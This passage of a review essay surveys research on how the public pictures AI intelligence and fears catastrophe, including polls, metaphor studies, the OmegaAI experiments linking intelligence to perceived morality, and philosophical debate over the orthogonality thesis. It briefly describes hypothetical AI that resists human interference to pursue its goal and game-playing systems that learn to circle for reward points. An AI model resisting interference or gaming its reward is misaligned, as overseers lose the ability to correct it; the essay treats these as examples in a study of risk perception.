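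Social cunning is nearly absent from these pictures of AI. The assistants and friends people imagined are there to help, and one participant described a genius friend "who doesn't have a high emotional capacity". None of the 20 types consists of politicians, con men or schemers. The closest is "thief", which only 57 people chose, mostly to describe AI copying artists' work and taking jobs. Sternberg's participants also mentioned decency far more than cunning when they described intelligent people.

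The question may have discouraged darker answers. It asked how AI works, which encourages people to think about chatbots they have used recently. A question about how a far more capable AI might behave could have led more people to describe AI as a schemer. A few people still mentioned danger, comparing AI to a tame wolf or the Terminator.

Other researchers also started from metaphors but found only three folk beliefs about AI: the unknown, the assistants and the machines. "Machines" is close to the calculation picture, and "assistants" to the friendly kind of social skill. "The unknown" matches none of the three pictures of intelligence, but it may matter a lot for risk, since people can fear a thing because they have no idea what it is. The researchers didn't test which of these beliefs go with fear of catastrophe.

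### What the metaphors predict

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. They then checked how well the metaphors predicted the answers, adding information in three stages:

| Information used | Share of variation in trust | Share of variation in willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Date, gender, race, age and use of AI | 12% | 10% |
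| The 20 types of metaphor | 3% more | 2% more |
| Human-likeness, warmth and competence | 6% more | 5% more |

The full model explained about a fifth of the variation in trust (r-squared = 0.21) and adoption (r-squared = 0.18). Cheng and colleagues describe the metaphors and scores as strong predictors, but more than half of the explained variation comes from demographics and how often people use AI.

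How often people used AI predicted both outcomes best, followed by the warmth and competence of their metaphors. Among the types of metaphor, "god" and "brain" were associated with more trust, and "thief" with less. The result for "god" is surprising because people who compare AI to an all-knowing deity might be expected to fear it. Perhaps enormous power doesn't frighten people when it seems to be on their side. Only 141 people gave a "god" metaphor, though, and one of them complained that this deity lacked empathy and morality.

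Trust in AI and adoption of it don't measure fear of catastrophe. Someone can trust a chatbot with a recipe and still think that its successors may escape human control, or distrust it only because it makes things up, which is no reason to expect it to take over the world. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since someone who has just written that AI is a thief will probably not then say they trust it. Because the researchers surveyed each person once, they don't claim that the metaphors caused the attitudes.

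Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and average perceived warmth rose by 41%, while average perceived competence fell by 8%, even though AI systems were improving. More people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. If this trend has continued, the public is coming to see AI less as a calculator and more as a helpful colleague, but not as a schemer. People who come to see AI this way should find it easier to believe that it can influence them and harder to believe that it would want anything bad.

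### Definitions of AI

In 2019, before people had chatbots to talk to, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published *Scary Robots*, a British survey of 1,078 people. Of the 622 who answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend, 42% described computers doing something like human thinking, such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Another 36 people simply wrote "scary", "creepy" or something similar.

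The researchers then presented eight hopes and fears, including the possibility that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. This idea concerned 45% of respondents and excited 7%. More people thought it likely (30%) than unlikely (16%), so a fair number of British people already found it plausible years before ChatGPT. But the question was about power, not intelligence, so people could answer it without any view on whether intelligence brings power.

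Cave and colleagues suspected that people who think of AI as robots will worry about killer robots and overlook biased algorithms. That is plausible, but they broke the results down by age, gender and social class, not by how people had described AI.

Most surveys make such a comparison harder by defining AI before they ask about it. The definition replaces part of the respondent's own picture of AI and may affect the answers. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll that described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and put the figure at 48%. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's wording may have made people imagine hostile machines. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the gap can't be attributed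 to the description alone. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varied only the description.

### Reasons for doubting the danger

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. In a first survey of Americans, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% of this sample disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes:

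| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Only some of these reasons concern what AI is or can do. "People will control AI", "AI isn't capable of it" and "AI has no body" add up to 14.4%, and the true share may be lower because one answer could contain several reasons. "AI isn't a threat yet" is also partly about ability. For example, one person wrote that Siri couldn't even take down their text messages reliably. Including that theme raises the maximum to 36%, so most of the people who rejected the statement didn't mention the nature or abilities of AI when explaining why.

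The minority who did talk about AI itself often sounded as though they were picturing a calculator. One wrote, "AI is still a programmable machine, not capable of taking over the world." Others said that AI would do only what people programmed it to do, or that it had no reason to take over because it had no emotions. Bostrom's argument requires only that an AI have a goal that more resources would help it achieve, so it applies even to an AI without emotions. But a person who thinks of AI as a calculator may not think of it as having goals.

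The low share is weaker evidence than it seems that these pictures are unimportant. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so it was natural to reply that those were worse. Someone who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" may have thought so because they pictured AI as something like a calculator. Respondents may also have left out their picture of AI because people rarely mention what they take for granted.

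Stated reasons may also be rationalisations. A respondent might find the idea of extinction by computer silly, tick "disagree", and think of a reason only when asked for one in the next question. The share of respondents who talk about programmable machines could therefore be too high as well as too low.

A more basic problem is that Rethink Priorities formally categorized only the reasons given by people who disagreed. If the people who agreed were just as likely to think of AI as a programmable machine, that belief wouldn't explain the disagreement.

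In the organisation's April 2023 poll, the same people answered several questions. An estimated 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. At least two thirds of the first group therefore did not consider extinction even moderately likely in that time.

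Rethink Priorities compared how strongly three beliefs about AI were associated with worry about it in daily life. Expecting AI to do more harm than good had the strongest association, followed by expecting it to cause human extinction, then expecting it to surpass human intelligence. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more supportive of pausing its development.

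Believing that machines will surpass people, the first step in the argument for AI risk, thus seems to do little by itself to make people worry. This would make sense if many of them imagine superhuman intelligence as harmless. But they might instead imagine a powerful machine and assume that it will have good goals or that it is more than 50 years away. The poll included no question about what they thought "more intelligent" meant.

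### How worried people are

In October 2025, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a survey published by the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 American adults to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then surveillance and control by authoritarian governments. Handing over more and more control to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The averages in the middle of the list were close together, so the gap between seventh and thirteenth place may be partly chance.

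Both leading concerns are about deceiving people. The public evidently connects AI with cunning, but it is the cunning of the scammer or propagandist who uses it. A person can fear this misuse while thinking of the AI itself as a mere tool.

The survey's definition of superintelligence included gaining the power to shape civilisation. Respondents who thought intelligence brings no power could express this only by rating the whole scenario low. But respondents could also give a low rating because they thought superintelligence was far off or likely to be friendly.

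About half of the participants read a longer description of each concern. The one for superintelligence gave a short version of the instrumental convergence argument, in which a machine told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from interfering. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had settled views, or that their concern depends on values as much as on facts.

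*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Its own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, conducted in June 2025, found that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. People can evidently be concerned when a pollster asks, yet not give the matter much thought.

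Trippenbach and several co-authors work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they tested which messages might do so. Among 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to existential risk messages to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their lack of any personal experience comparable to an AI takeover. If they are right, someone could hold the conception of intelligence that makes AI look dangerous and still avoid thinking about the danger. The test measured how well messages motivate people, though, and people can believe a message that doesn't motivate them.

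### An hour with a worried expert

An audience that wants to hear the argument may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares, the MIRI president, talk about his book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

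Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if AI companies went largely unhindered. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when only some people change their answers. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

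People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This audience was very different from the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Soares also co-wrote the study with Kestin, and it had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people who have just heard such a talk may feel some pressure to report more worry.

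The result still suggests that an hour of argument can change the views of some willing listeners, whereas an extra paragraph in a questionnaire had almost no effect. The listeners may have come to picture superintelligence differently, or changed their minds about its goals or about whether companies can control it. The survey recorded only the final probability, so its results can't show which of these happened.

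### Rival explanations of concern

Even if people who picture AI as cunning were found to worry more about it, the picture might not be the reason. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who were more concerned about one thing tended to be more concerned about everything, from job losses to slaughterbots. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in all 16 ratings. Someone who worries a lot about AI in general may well both describe it as a schemer and fear that it will kill everyone. To find a specific link with catastrophe, researchers would have to test whether a person's picture of AI predicts their fear of superintelligence after controlling for their general worry about AI.

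Age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and self-rated knowledge of AI together accounted for only 8% of the variation in overall concern about AI, according to Travis M. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, while self-rated knowledge made no clear difference.

Values may be more important. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and measured four general outlooks:

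- **Individualism:** people should look after themselves without help or interference from society.
- **Egalitarianism:** there should be more equality between groups.
- **Risk aversion:** it is better to avoid risks in life generally.
- **Techno-scepticism:** new technology is uncomfortable, and the people behind it are mainly after profit.

The statistical model explained 27% of the variation in how much people expected to benefit personally from AI and 26% of the variation in how much they expected society to benefit. Removing the influence of the four outlooks roughly halved these figures, to 13% and 11%.

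Techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI. But part of this result is close to circular, because one sign of techno-scepticism was agreeing that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who think this about technology in general are likely to think it about AI too.

Risk-averse people were, if anything, more supportive of AI, though they are usually warier of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take this to mean that general caution and distrust of technology are largely separate. The result is also a reason not to treat worry about AI as simple timidity. But their questions were about benefits, use and regulation, and they asked them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when a cautious person may have been thinking of medical scans and spam filters.

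Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, examined concern about AI more directly in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. They link this concern to experience with tools like ChatGPT, trust in science, gender, and whether people prefer precaution or unrestricted innovation. Using a chatbot can change both how people picture AI and how much they worry about it. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case is less likely to compare AI to a god. This makes experience a difficult factor for researchers who study how people picture AI.

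Dong, Conway and their co-authors asked 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People's fear depended on the gap between the psychological traits they thought a job required and those they thought AI could have. This finding complicates the idea that people fear AI because they think it is too clever. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* explains that in some countries people strongly feared AI doctors and care workers because they thought AI lacked empathy.

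These people feared a machine with too little social skill. The calculation picture might therefore make someone less afraid of an AI takeover but more afraid of being nursed by a robot. If a survey combined the two fears into a single score for "concern about AI", these effects could cancel out.

### Asking the same people both questions

No known study has tested whether people's conceptions of intelligence go with their fear of catastrophic AI, but three surveys come fairly close.

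*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 about what would make an AI seem socially intelligent, whether current AI had social intelligence, and what worried them about it. Participants readily attributed social intelligence to current AI, mostly because of how it behaved rather than because they believed it had intentions of its own.

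These participants were thus willing to credit a machine with social skill, though we might have expected people who see intelligence as a feel for people to refuse. However, the machine they pictured had no intentions, so it would not scheme. The survey also defined social intelligence for everyone at the start, and it focused on chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, which are far from superintelligence.

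*Welcome to the Brave New World* used two national surveys in the United States, one about work and one about daily life, to study how people define AI. The definitions differed between the two settings. A person may therefore have no single picture of AI that a researcher could match to their fears, and might, for example, think of a rival at work and a search engine at home.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected definitions of AI and 86 distinct fears from members of the American public. The most common definition was "a human-like computer capable of learning". Older people and those who knew more about AI preferred words such as "artificial" and "fast", while younger people and those who knew less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". Researchers could use answers like these to check whether people who call AI fast have different fears from people who call it smart. They would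 have to control for age and knowledge of AI, and the results would still concern how people define AI, not what they think intelligence is.

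## Experiments that vary how intelligent an AI is said to be

Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with about 3,900 people in the United Kingdom. They tested whether people who read that a machine is more intelligent also expect it to be more moral, and how this affects trust and fear.

In all nine experiments, people expected the more intelligent machine to be more moral, and they usually trusted it more. But their fear rose in some experiments, stayed the same in others and fell slightly in two.

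### Forecasts, vaccines and breakthroughs

Myers and Everett call their first four experiments pilot studies, though each had more than 300 participants. In Pilot A, people read one of two forecasts, both supposedly from experts. The optimistic forecast was that AI would probably become far more intelligent than the cleverest human. The pessimistic one was that AI would never be smart in the way people are, because chatbots only repeat words without understanding them.

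Participants then rated near-future AI on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Those who read the optimistic forecast expected AI to be more moral (an average of 3.20 against 2.57) and more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26). They also expected it to be more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). The difference was larger for danger (Cohen's d = 0.70) than for morality (d = 0.48).

The optimistic forecast also suggested that the change might come sooner than people think, so its readers may have reacted to the timing. A related experiment makes this less likely. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Menon and Zhang told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and an early date didn't make people significantly more alarmed. Their experiment was about jobs, though, and people may react differently to a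 date for superintelligence.

In Pilot B, some participants read that an imaginary AI called OmegaAI had identified a promising vaccine in minutes, and others read that its answers made almost no biological sense. Participants rated the successful OmegaAI as more moral (3.65 against 2.72), but they may have been giving it credit for helping people. Myers and Everett recognised this problem and described intelligence in more general terms from then on.

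In Pilots C and D, each participant rated OmegaAI twice, first when it was described as roughly as capable as existing chatbots and again after a breakthrough in machine learning. The breakthrough made OmegaAI either "super intelligent" or "super moral", depending on the group. In the "super intelligent" group, the average morality rating rose from 3.22 to 3.46 in Pilot C, which presented OmegaAI as a chatbot, and from 2.68 to 3.12 in Pilot D, which presented it as an autonomous agent.

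These increases are small and start from a low point. In all four pilots, people still rated the more intelligent AI as less moral than the average human.

### OmegaAI and Tom

People might make the same inference about anybody clever, so the next two experiments compared OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, 695 participants read that experts had found either OmegaAI or Tom to be "extremely high" or "very low" in either intelligence or morality, and had to assume that the experts were right. The study defined intelligence as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. This definition covers the calculation and knowledge pictures but doesn't mention skill with people.

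Being described as highly intelligent raised the morality rating from 2.55 to 3.49 for OmegaAI and from 4.25 to 4.85 for Tom (partial eta-squared = 0.11). People still expected an unintelligent Tom to be more moral than a highly intelligent OmegaAI.

Study 1b, with 739 participants, described Tom or OmegaAI as very low in one of the two traits until a breakthrough raised it dramatically. OmegaAI improved through machine learning, while Tom took a pill. Gaining intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating from 2.43 to 3.54, but Tom's only from 3.99 to 4.22. The statistical model estimated the difference between these increases, the interaction effect, at 0.89 points.

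OmegaAI's greater room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because Tom's starting score was still three points below the top of the scale. Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as coming naturally to humans, but think a machine would have to work out right and wrong by computation, so a machine with more computing ability would be better at it.

People also inferred intelligence from morality. When OmegaAI became more moral, its intelligence rating rose from 4.26 to 5.25, and when Tom did, his rose from 3.61 to 4.16. This looks like a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others. Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect explains their results, because the size of the effect depended on which trait changed and whether the agent was a man or a machine. That is a good argument against an equally strong halo effect for every trait and agent, but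 a less uniform one could still explain part of the results.

### When intelligence means only reaching goals

Participants may have been using "intelligence" in its everyday sense, which for many people includes decent behaviour such as admitting mistakes. If so, the inference from intelligence to morality was partly a matter of definition. Studies 2a and 2b therefore kept the same descriptions but added the goal-achievement definition, so participants had to think "only" of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards.

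These studies also replaced the single question about morality with separate measures of moral competence and moral motivation. For motivation, participants rated how much the agent cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

Knowing what people consider wrong takes some ability, so we can reasonably expect an AI that is better at achieving goals to have more moral competence. But defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals gives no reason to expect more moral motivation. Bostrom's sand-counting machine would be extremely intelligent by this definition, even though its only goal would be to count sand.

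The 353 participants in Study 2a expected both to increase. Their average ratings were:

| Rating | OmegaAI, low intelligence | OmegaAI, high intelligence | Tom, low intelligence | Tom, high intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.08 | 4.01 | 3.05 | 5.64 |
| Moral motivation | 2.77 | 4.03 | 3.79 | 4.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.51 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.61 |
| Danger | 4.60 | 4.49 | 3.65 | 4.10 |

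Described intelligence had a larger effect on perceived competence (partial eta-squared 0.50) than on perceived motivation (0.16), but the effect on motivation was still substantial. Describing both OmegaAI and Tom as brilliant also made people trust OmegaAI almost as much as Tom.

Study 2b, with 362 participants, used a breakthrough instead and got similar results. Moral competence rose by about two and a half points for both agents. Moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51 for OmegaAI but only from 3.94 to 4.78 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose from 2.48 to 4.52, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

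In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people how a leap in intelligence would change each trait. Participants answered on a slider from −50 ("drastically reduced") to 50 ("drastically increased"), with 0 for no change. Someone who accepted the orthogonality thesis could have left moral motivation at 0. On average, people moved it to 14 for OmegaAI and 12 for Tom, and moved moral competence to 19 for both. People therefore link intelligence to good intentions when asked about it outright, not only when they rate the two separately.

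#### Did the definition change the judgment?

Studies 1a and 2a had similar designs but defined intelligence differently, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the definition does. The same is true of Studies 1b and 2b. Only the trust and danger questions were the same throughout:

| Effect of higher intelligence on ratings of OmegaAI | Broad definition | Goal-achievement definition |
|---|---|---|
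| Trust, high against low (1a, 2a) | +1.59 | +1.97 |
| Trust, before and after a breakthrough (1b, 2b) | +1.80 | +2.04 |
| Danger, high against low (1a, 2a) | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Danger, before and after a breakthrough (1b, 2b) | +0.02 | −0.37 |

Higher intelligence did not raise the danger ratings more in Studies 2a and 2b, as it should have if the goal-achievement definition makes AI look dangerous. The small differences were in the opposite direction. This is some of the best available evidence against the idea that people would worry more about AI if they understood "intelligence" as AI researchers do.

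One reason may be that the definition supports inferring power from intelligence but doesn't specify the machine's goals. The participants seem to have assumed that those goals would be good. People who accept that a machine will achieve its goals can still be calm if they think those goals include helping others and being fair.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. Myers and Everett didn't randomly assign people to one definition or the other, so the samples may have differed. The descriptions in Studies 2a and 2b also mentioned knowledge and problem solving. Participants rated the high-intelligence agents as much better at achieving goals, but they could have done so while still thinking of intelligence in their usual way. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomise the definition and then ask participants how dangerous the machine is.

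### More trustworthy and more dangerous

Trust and danger sound like opposites, but people can trust a surgeon and still know that a surgeon could kill them. In Study 3, participants expected the leap in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (+18 on the slider) and more dangerous (+13). For the other eight experiments, these were the effects of higher intelligence on the 7-point ratings of AI:

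| Experiment | Comparison | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | pessimistic and optimistic forecasts | +0.54 | +1.03 |
| Pilot B | failure and success with a vaccine | +1.53 | −0.32 |
| Pilot C | existing chatbot, then superintelligence | −0.18 | +0.83 |
| Pilot D | basic autonomous agent, then superintelligence | +0.41 | +0.89 |
| Study 1a | very low and very high intelligence | +1.59 | +0.01 |
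| Study 1b | very low intelligence, then a breakthrough | +1.80 | +0.02 |
| Study 2a | very low and very high intelligence | +1.97 | −0.11 |
| Study 2b | very low intelligence, then a breakthrough | +2.04 | −0.37 |

Myers and Everett write that intelligence increased trust in all their studies, but in Pilot C it slightly reduced trust. The evidence that intelligence reduced perceived danger is also weak. They report a Bayes factor for each result, which is how many times more probable the data are with an effect than without one. For the two significant falls in perceived danger, in Pilot B and Study 2b, it was about 1, so the data favour neither an effect nor its absence.

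The results look less erratic if we consider where each comparison starts. Pilots A, C and D compared something like existing AI with a superhuman AI, and danger ratings rose by about a point each time. Pilot B and Studies 1a to 2b started with an AI that was very unintelligent or had failed its test. That AI was already rated about 4.4 to 4.7 for danger, whereas the more ordinary AI in the other pilots was rated about 4. An unintelligent machine can hurt people by making mistakes, such as recommending a useless vaccine. Making it more intelligent may reduce that danger but add the danger of a powerful machine.

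This explanation is tentative, because it relies on comparing different groups of people and Myers and Everett didn't test it. In Study 3, OmegaAI started out very unintelligent and people still expected the danger to grow, which doesn't fit the explanation well. But the public debate is about the change from today's AI to superintelligence, so Pilots A, C and D are the most relevant, and their results don't suggest that people are complacent. The effect on danger in these pilots was medium to large (d = 0.68 to 0.80), while the effect on morality was fairly small (d = 0.22 to 0.48).

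#### How the effects could cancel out

Myers and Everett explain the mixed results by two opposing effects. People expect a more intelligent machine to be capable of more harm, which raises their danger ratings, but also to have better intentions, which lowers them. If the two effects are about equal, the ratings stay the same even though participants have changed their minds about both the machine's capacity for harm and its intentions.

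Study 3 gives some support to this. Participants who expected a larger increase in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger, by 0.36 points for each extra point of motivation. People expected OmegaAI's motivation to rise by 14.2 points, which would take this much off the danger rating:

14.2 × 0.36 ≈ 5.1

Without that expected improvement in motivation, the danger rating would have risen by about 18 points instead of 13. This is a rough estimate, because the 0.36 comes from a correlation. Some participants may have liked the idea of AI and given it favourable answers to every question.

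Moral competence had no such effect on danger. Among people who expected the same increase in motivation, those who expected a larger increase in competence trusted the agent slightly less. Myers and Everett think this is because people are uneasy about a machine that learns more about morality without caring more about it.

Pilots C and D provide evidence against the explanation. If good intentions make an AI seem less dangerous, participants who read that OmegaAI had become "super moral" should have found it safer. Their danger ratings barely changed, from 4.10 to 4.12 in Pilot C and from 3.90 to 4.05 in Pilot D. In Pilot D, people also thought the "super moral" AI was much more intelligent, which could have offset the effect of its morality, but in Pilot C its intelligence rating hardly changed. Greater morality did reduce perceived danger in Studies 1a and 1b, where OmegaAI started out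 very immoral. An experiment that varied intelligence and morality at the same time, as Myers and Everett recommend, would be a better test.

In all five studies that included Tom, people on average saw him as more dangerous when he was described as more intelligent, although the increase in Study 1a was small enough to be chance. Myers and Everett write at one point that higher intelligence reduced people's fear of humans, but their own averages show the opposite. People may find it easier to imagine cunning in a man than in a machine. Myers and Everett also suggest that people see an immoral man as cruel but an immoral AI as merely lacking moral understanding, which more intelligence might correct. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on an AI being cruel or lacking moral understanding.

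### Is the inference a mistake?

Myers and Everett call the belief that intelligence brings morality a "moral illusion", though they say their findings don't depend on the orthogonality thesis being true. If greater intelligence does make an agent more moral, the participants' belief is not an illusion.

Philosophers have long defended that view. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant based morality on reason. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses several modern versions of the argument. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of reasoning, including moral reasoning, so it should be able to see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. Railton suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove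 an AI's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from wanting to. A machine that wants only paperclips might write excellent ethics papers, but it would have no reason to give up its goal, because doing so would usually mean fewer paperclips. This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, but it is less effective against Railton, who argues about what AI systems are likely to learn in practice. If learning to respond to moral considerations involves being moved by them, the ability and the motive may tend to develop together, even if a system could in principle have one without the other.

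Häggström has set out a more formal argument with three premises: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is necessarily motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first and third premises each have many supporters among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the first. About 41% accepted or leaned towards the third, while 45% leaned against it.

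Dung answers that this link concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a philosopher who believes in the link would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting."

Dung also cites existing AI as a reason to separate intelligence from goals. In reinforcement learning, designers choose what to reward, and the system learns to maximize that reward. They can train very capable systems on almost any reward, even a pointless one, and some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also develop from any reward. In a summary of the paper, Dung adds that most of the argument rebuts objections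 to the orthogonality thesis rather than proving it.

So philosophers haven't shown that the participants were wrong, but the participants had little reason to be so confident, because they knew only that OmegaAI had become better at achieving its goals.

#### Right for the wrong reason

More capable AI systems do tend to agree better with people about morality, which is a possible defence of the participants' inference. But Myers and Everett credit safety training for this, so the inference could fail if competition led companies to spend less on safety, or if someone released a powerful model without safety training. They also think that such training produces good behaviour but not necessarily any concern for human welfare.

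If voters and politicians think that smarter AI is automatically safer, they may see less need for the safety work that has made the belief roughly true so far, and it could become less true as a result.

Participants may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would keep it well behaved, which would make their inference more sensible. Myers and Everett doubt this is the main explanation, because people made a similar inference about Tom, who had no developers, and because the breakthrough improved only OmegaAI's intelligence. But participants may have made the two inferences for different reasons. For example, anyone who has used a polite commercial chatbot could reasonably expect its successor to be polite too.

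### Imaginary machines and other experiments

All these results are participants' ratings of an agent described in a few paragraphs of text, and nobody had to trust OmegaAI with money or a password. The participants were British adults recruited online, and people elsewhere may connect intelligence and morality differently. Trust and danger were each rated with a single question, and the one about danger didn't specify what kind. One person may have been thinking of a wrong diagnosis and another of human extinction, so the ratings don't measure how likely people think a catastrophe is.

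Participants who rated an agent before and after a breakthrough could also see exactly what had changed, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Studies 1a and 2a avoid this problem because each person rated only one version, and the effect on morality appeared there too. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, makes it harder to select favorable results. Myers and Everett describe all nine studies as preregistered, but their supplementary notes list Study 1a as an exception while also linking to a registration for it.

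None of the experiments described an AI as good at persuading or outmanoeuvring people, which is a more serious gap for the question of AI risk. They therefore can't show whether people would fear such an AI more than one that is good at calculation. Most also left it unclear whether the AI acted on its own or could feel anything, both of which could affect how threatening it seems.

Other experiments suggest that people do not always infer morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett mention research by Koverola and colleagues (2022), in which people associated superhuman mental ability in technologically enhanced humans with immorality, the opposite of the OmegaAI result. Myers and Everett suggest that enhancing a human brain seems unnatural to people, whereas an AI is artificial anyway. This explanation is less convincing because people thought Tom became slightly more moral after taking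 the pill.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and those that seemed to have more mental agency also seemed to have more moral agency. But moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong, which bad people have as well as good ones. The finding is therefore more about responsibility than goodness, and it offers less support for the inference than it may seem to.

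Researchers have also varied whether AI is described in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version of an article mentioned how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". They compared readers' views before and after the article on 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which concerned how well AI would teach.

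A stronger message can quickly change people's impressions of AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited them with more developed thoughts and emotions. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools had no such effect.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about AI catastrophes. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions about this before and after the reading. Since several pages about catastrophe didn't clearly change that belief, it is less surprising that a one-paragraph definition of intelligence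 didn't make OmegaAI seem more dangerous.

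## Studies of beliefs about autonomy, feeling and fixed ability

People don't always find a more intelligent machine more dangerous. Their fear may depend more on whether they believe it acts on its own or has feelings. Their beliefs about human minds could matter too, since someone who thinks people can't become more intelligent may find it more upsetting when a machine overtakes them.

### An assistant called Corion

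*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults, designed to separate the effects of autonomy and feeling. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. Between versions, the researchers varied only Corion's autonomy, meaning the capacity to govern itself, and its sentience, meaning the capacity to sense and feel.

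The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. When a breeze cooled the room, it turned itself on, gave up its maths and read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until somebody needed another calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and was happy for the rest of the day, while the version without feelings noticed nothing.

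Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about AI in general. Some concerned harm, such as whether AI may hurt future generations. Others proposed bans on advanced developments, such as "AI-enhanced humans". Experiments 1 and 2 each varied one trait, and Experiments 3 and 4 varied both:

| Experiment | Participants | Trait | Effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
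|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | autonomy | rose (d = 0.28) | no clear change |
| 2 | 256 | feeling | rose (d = 0.32) | rose (d = 0.30) |
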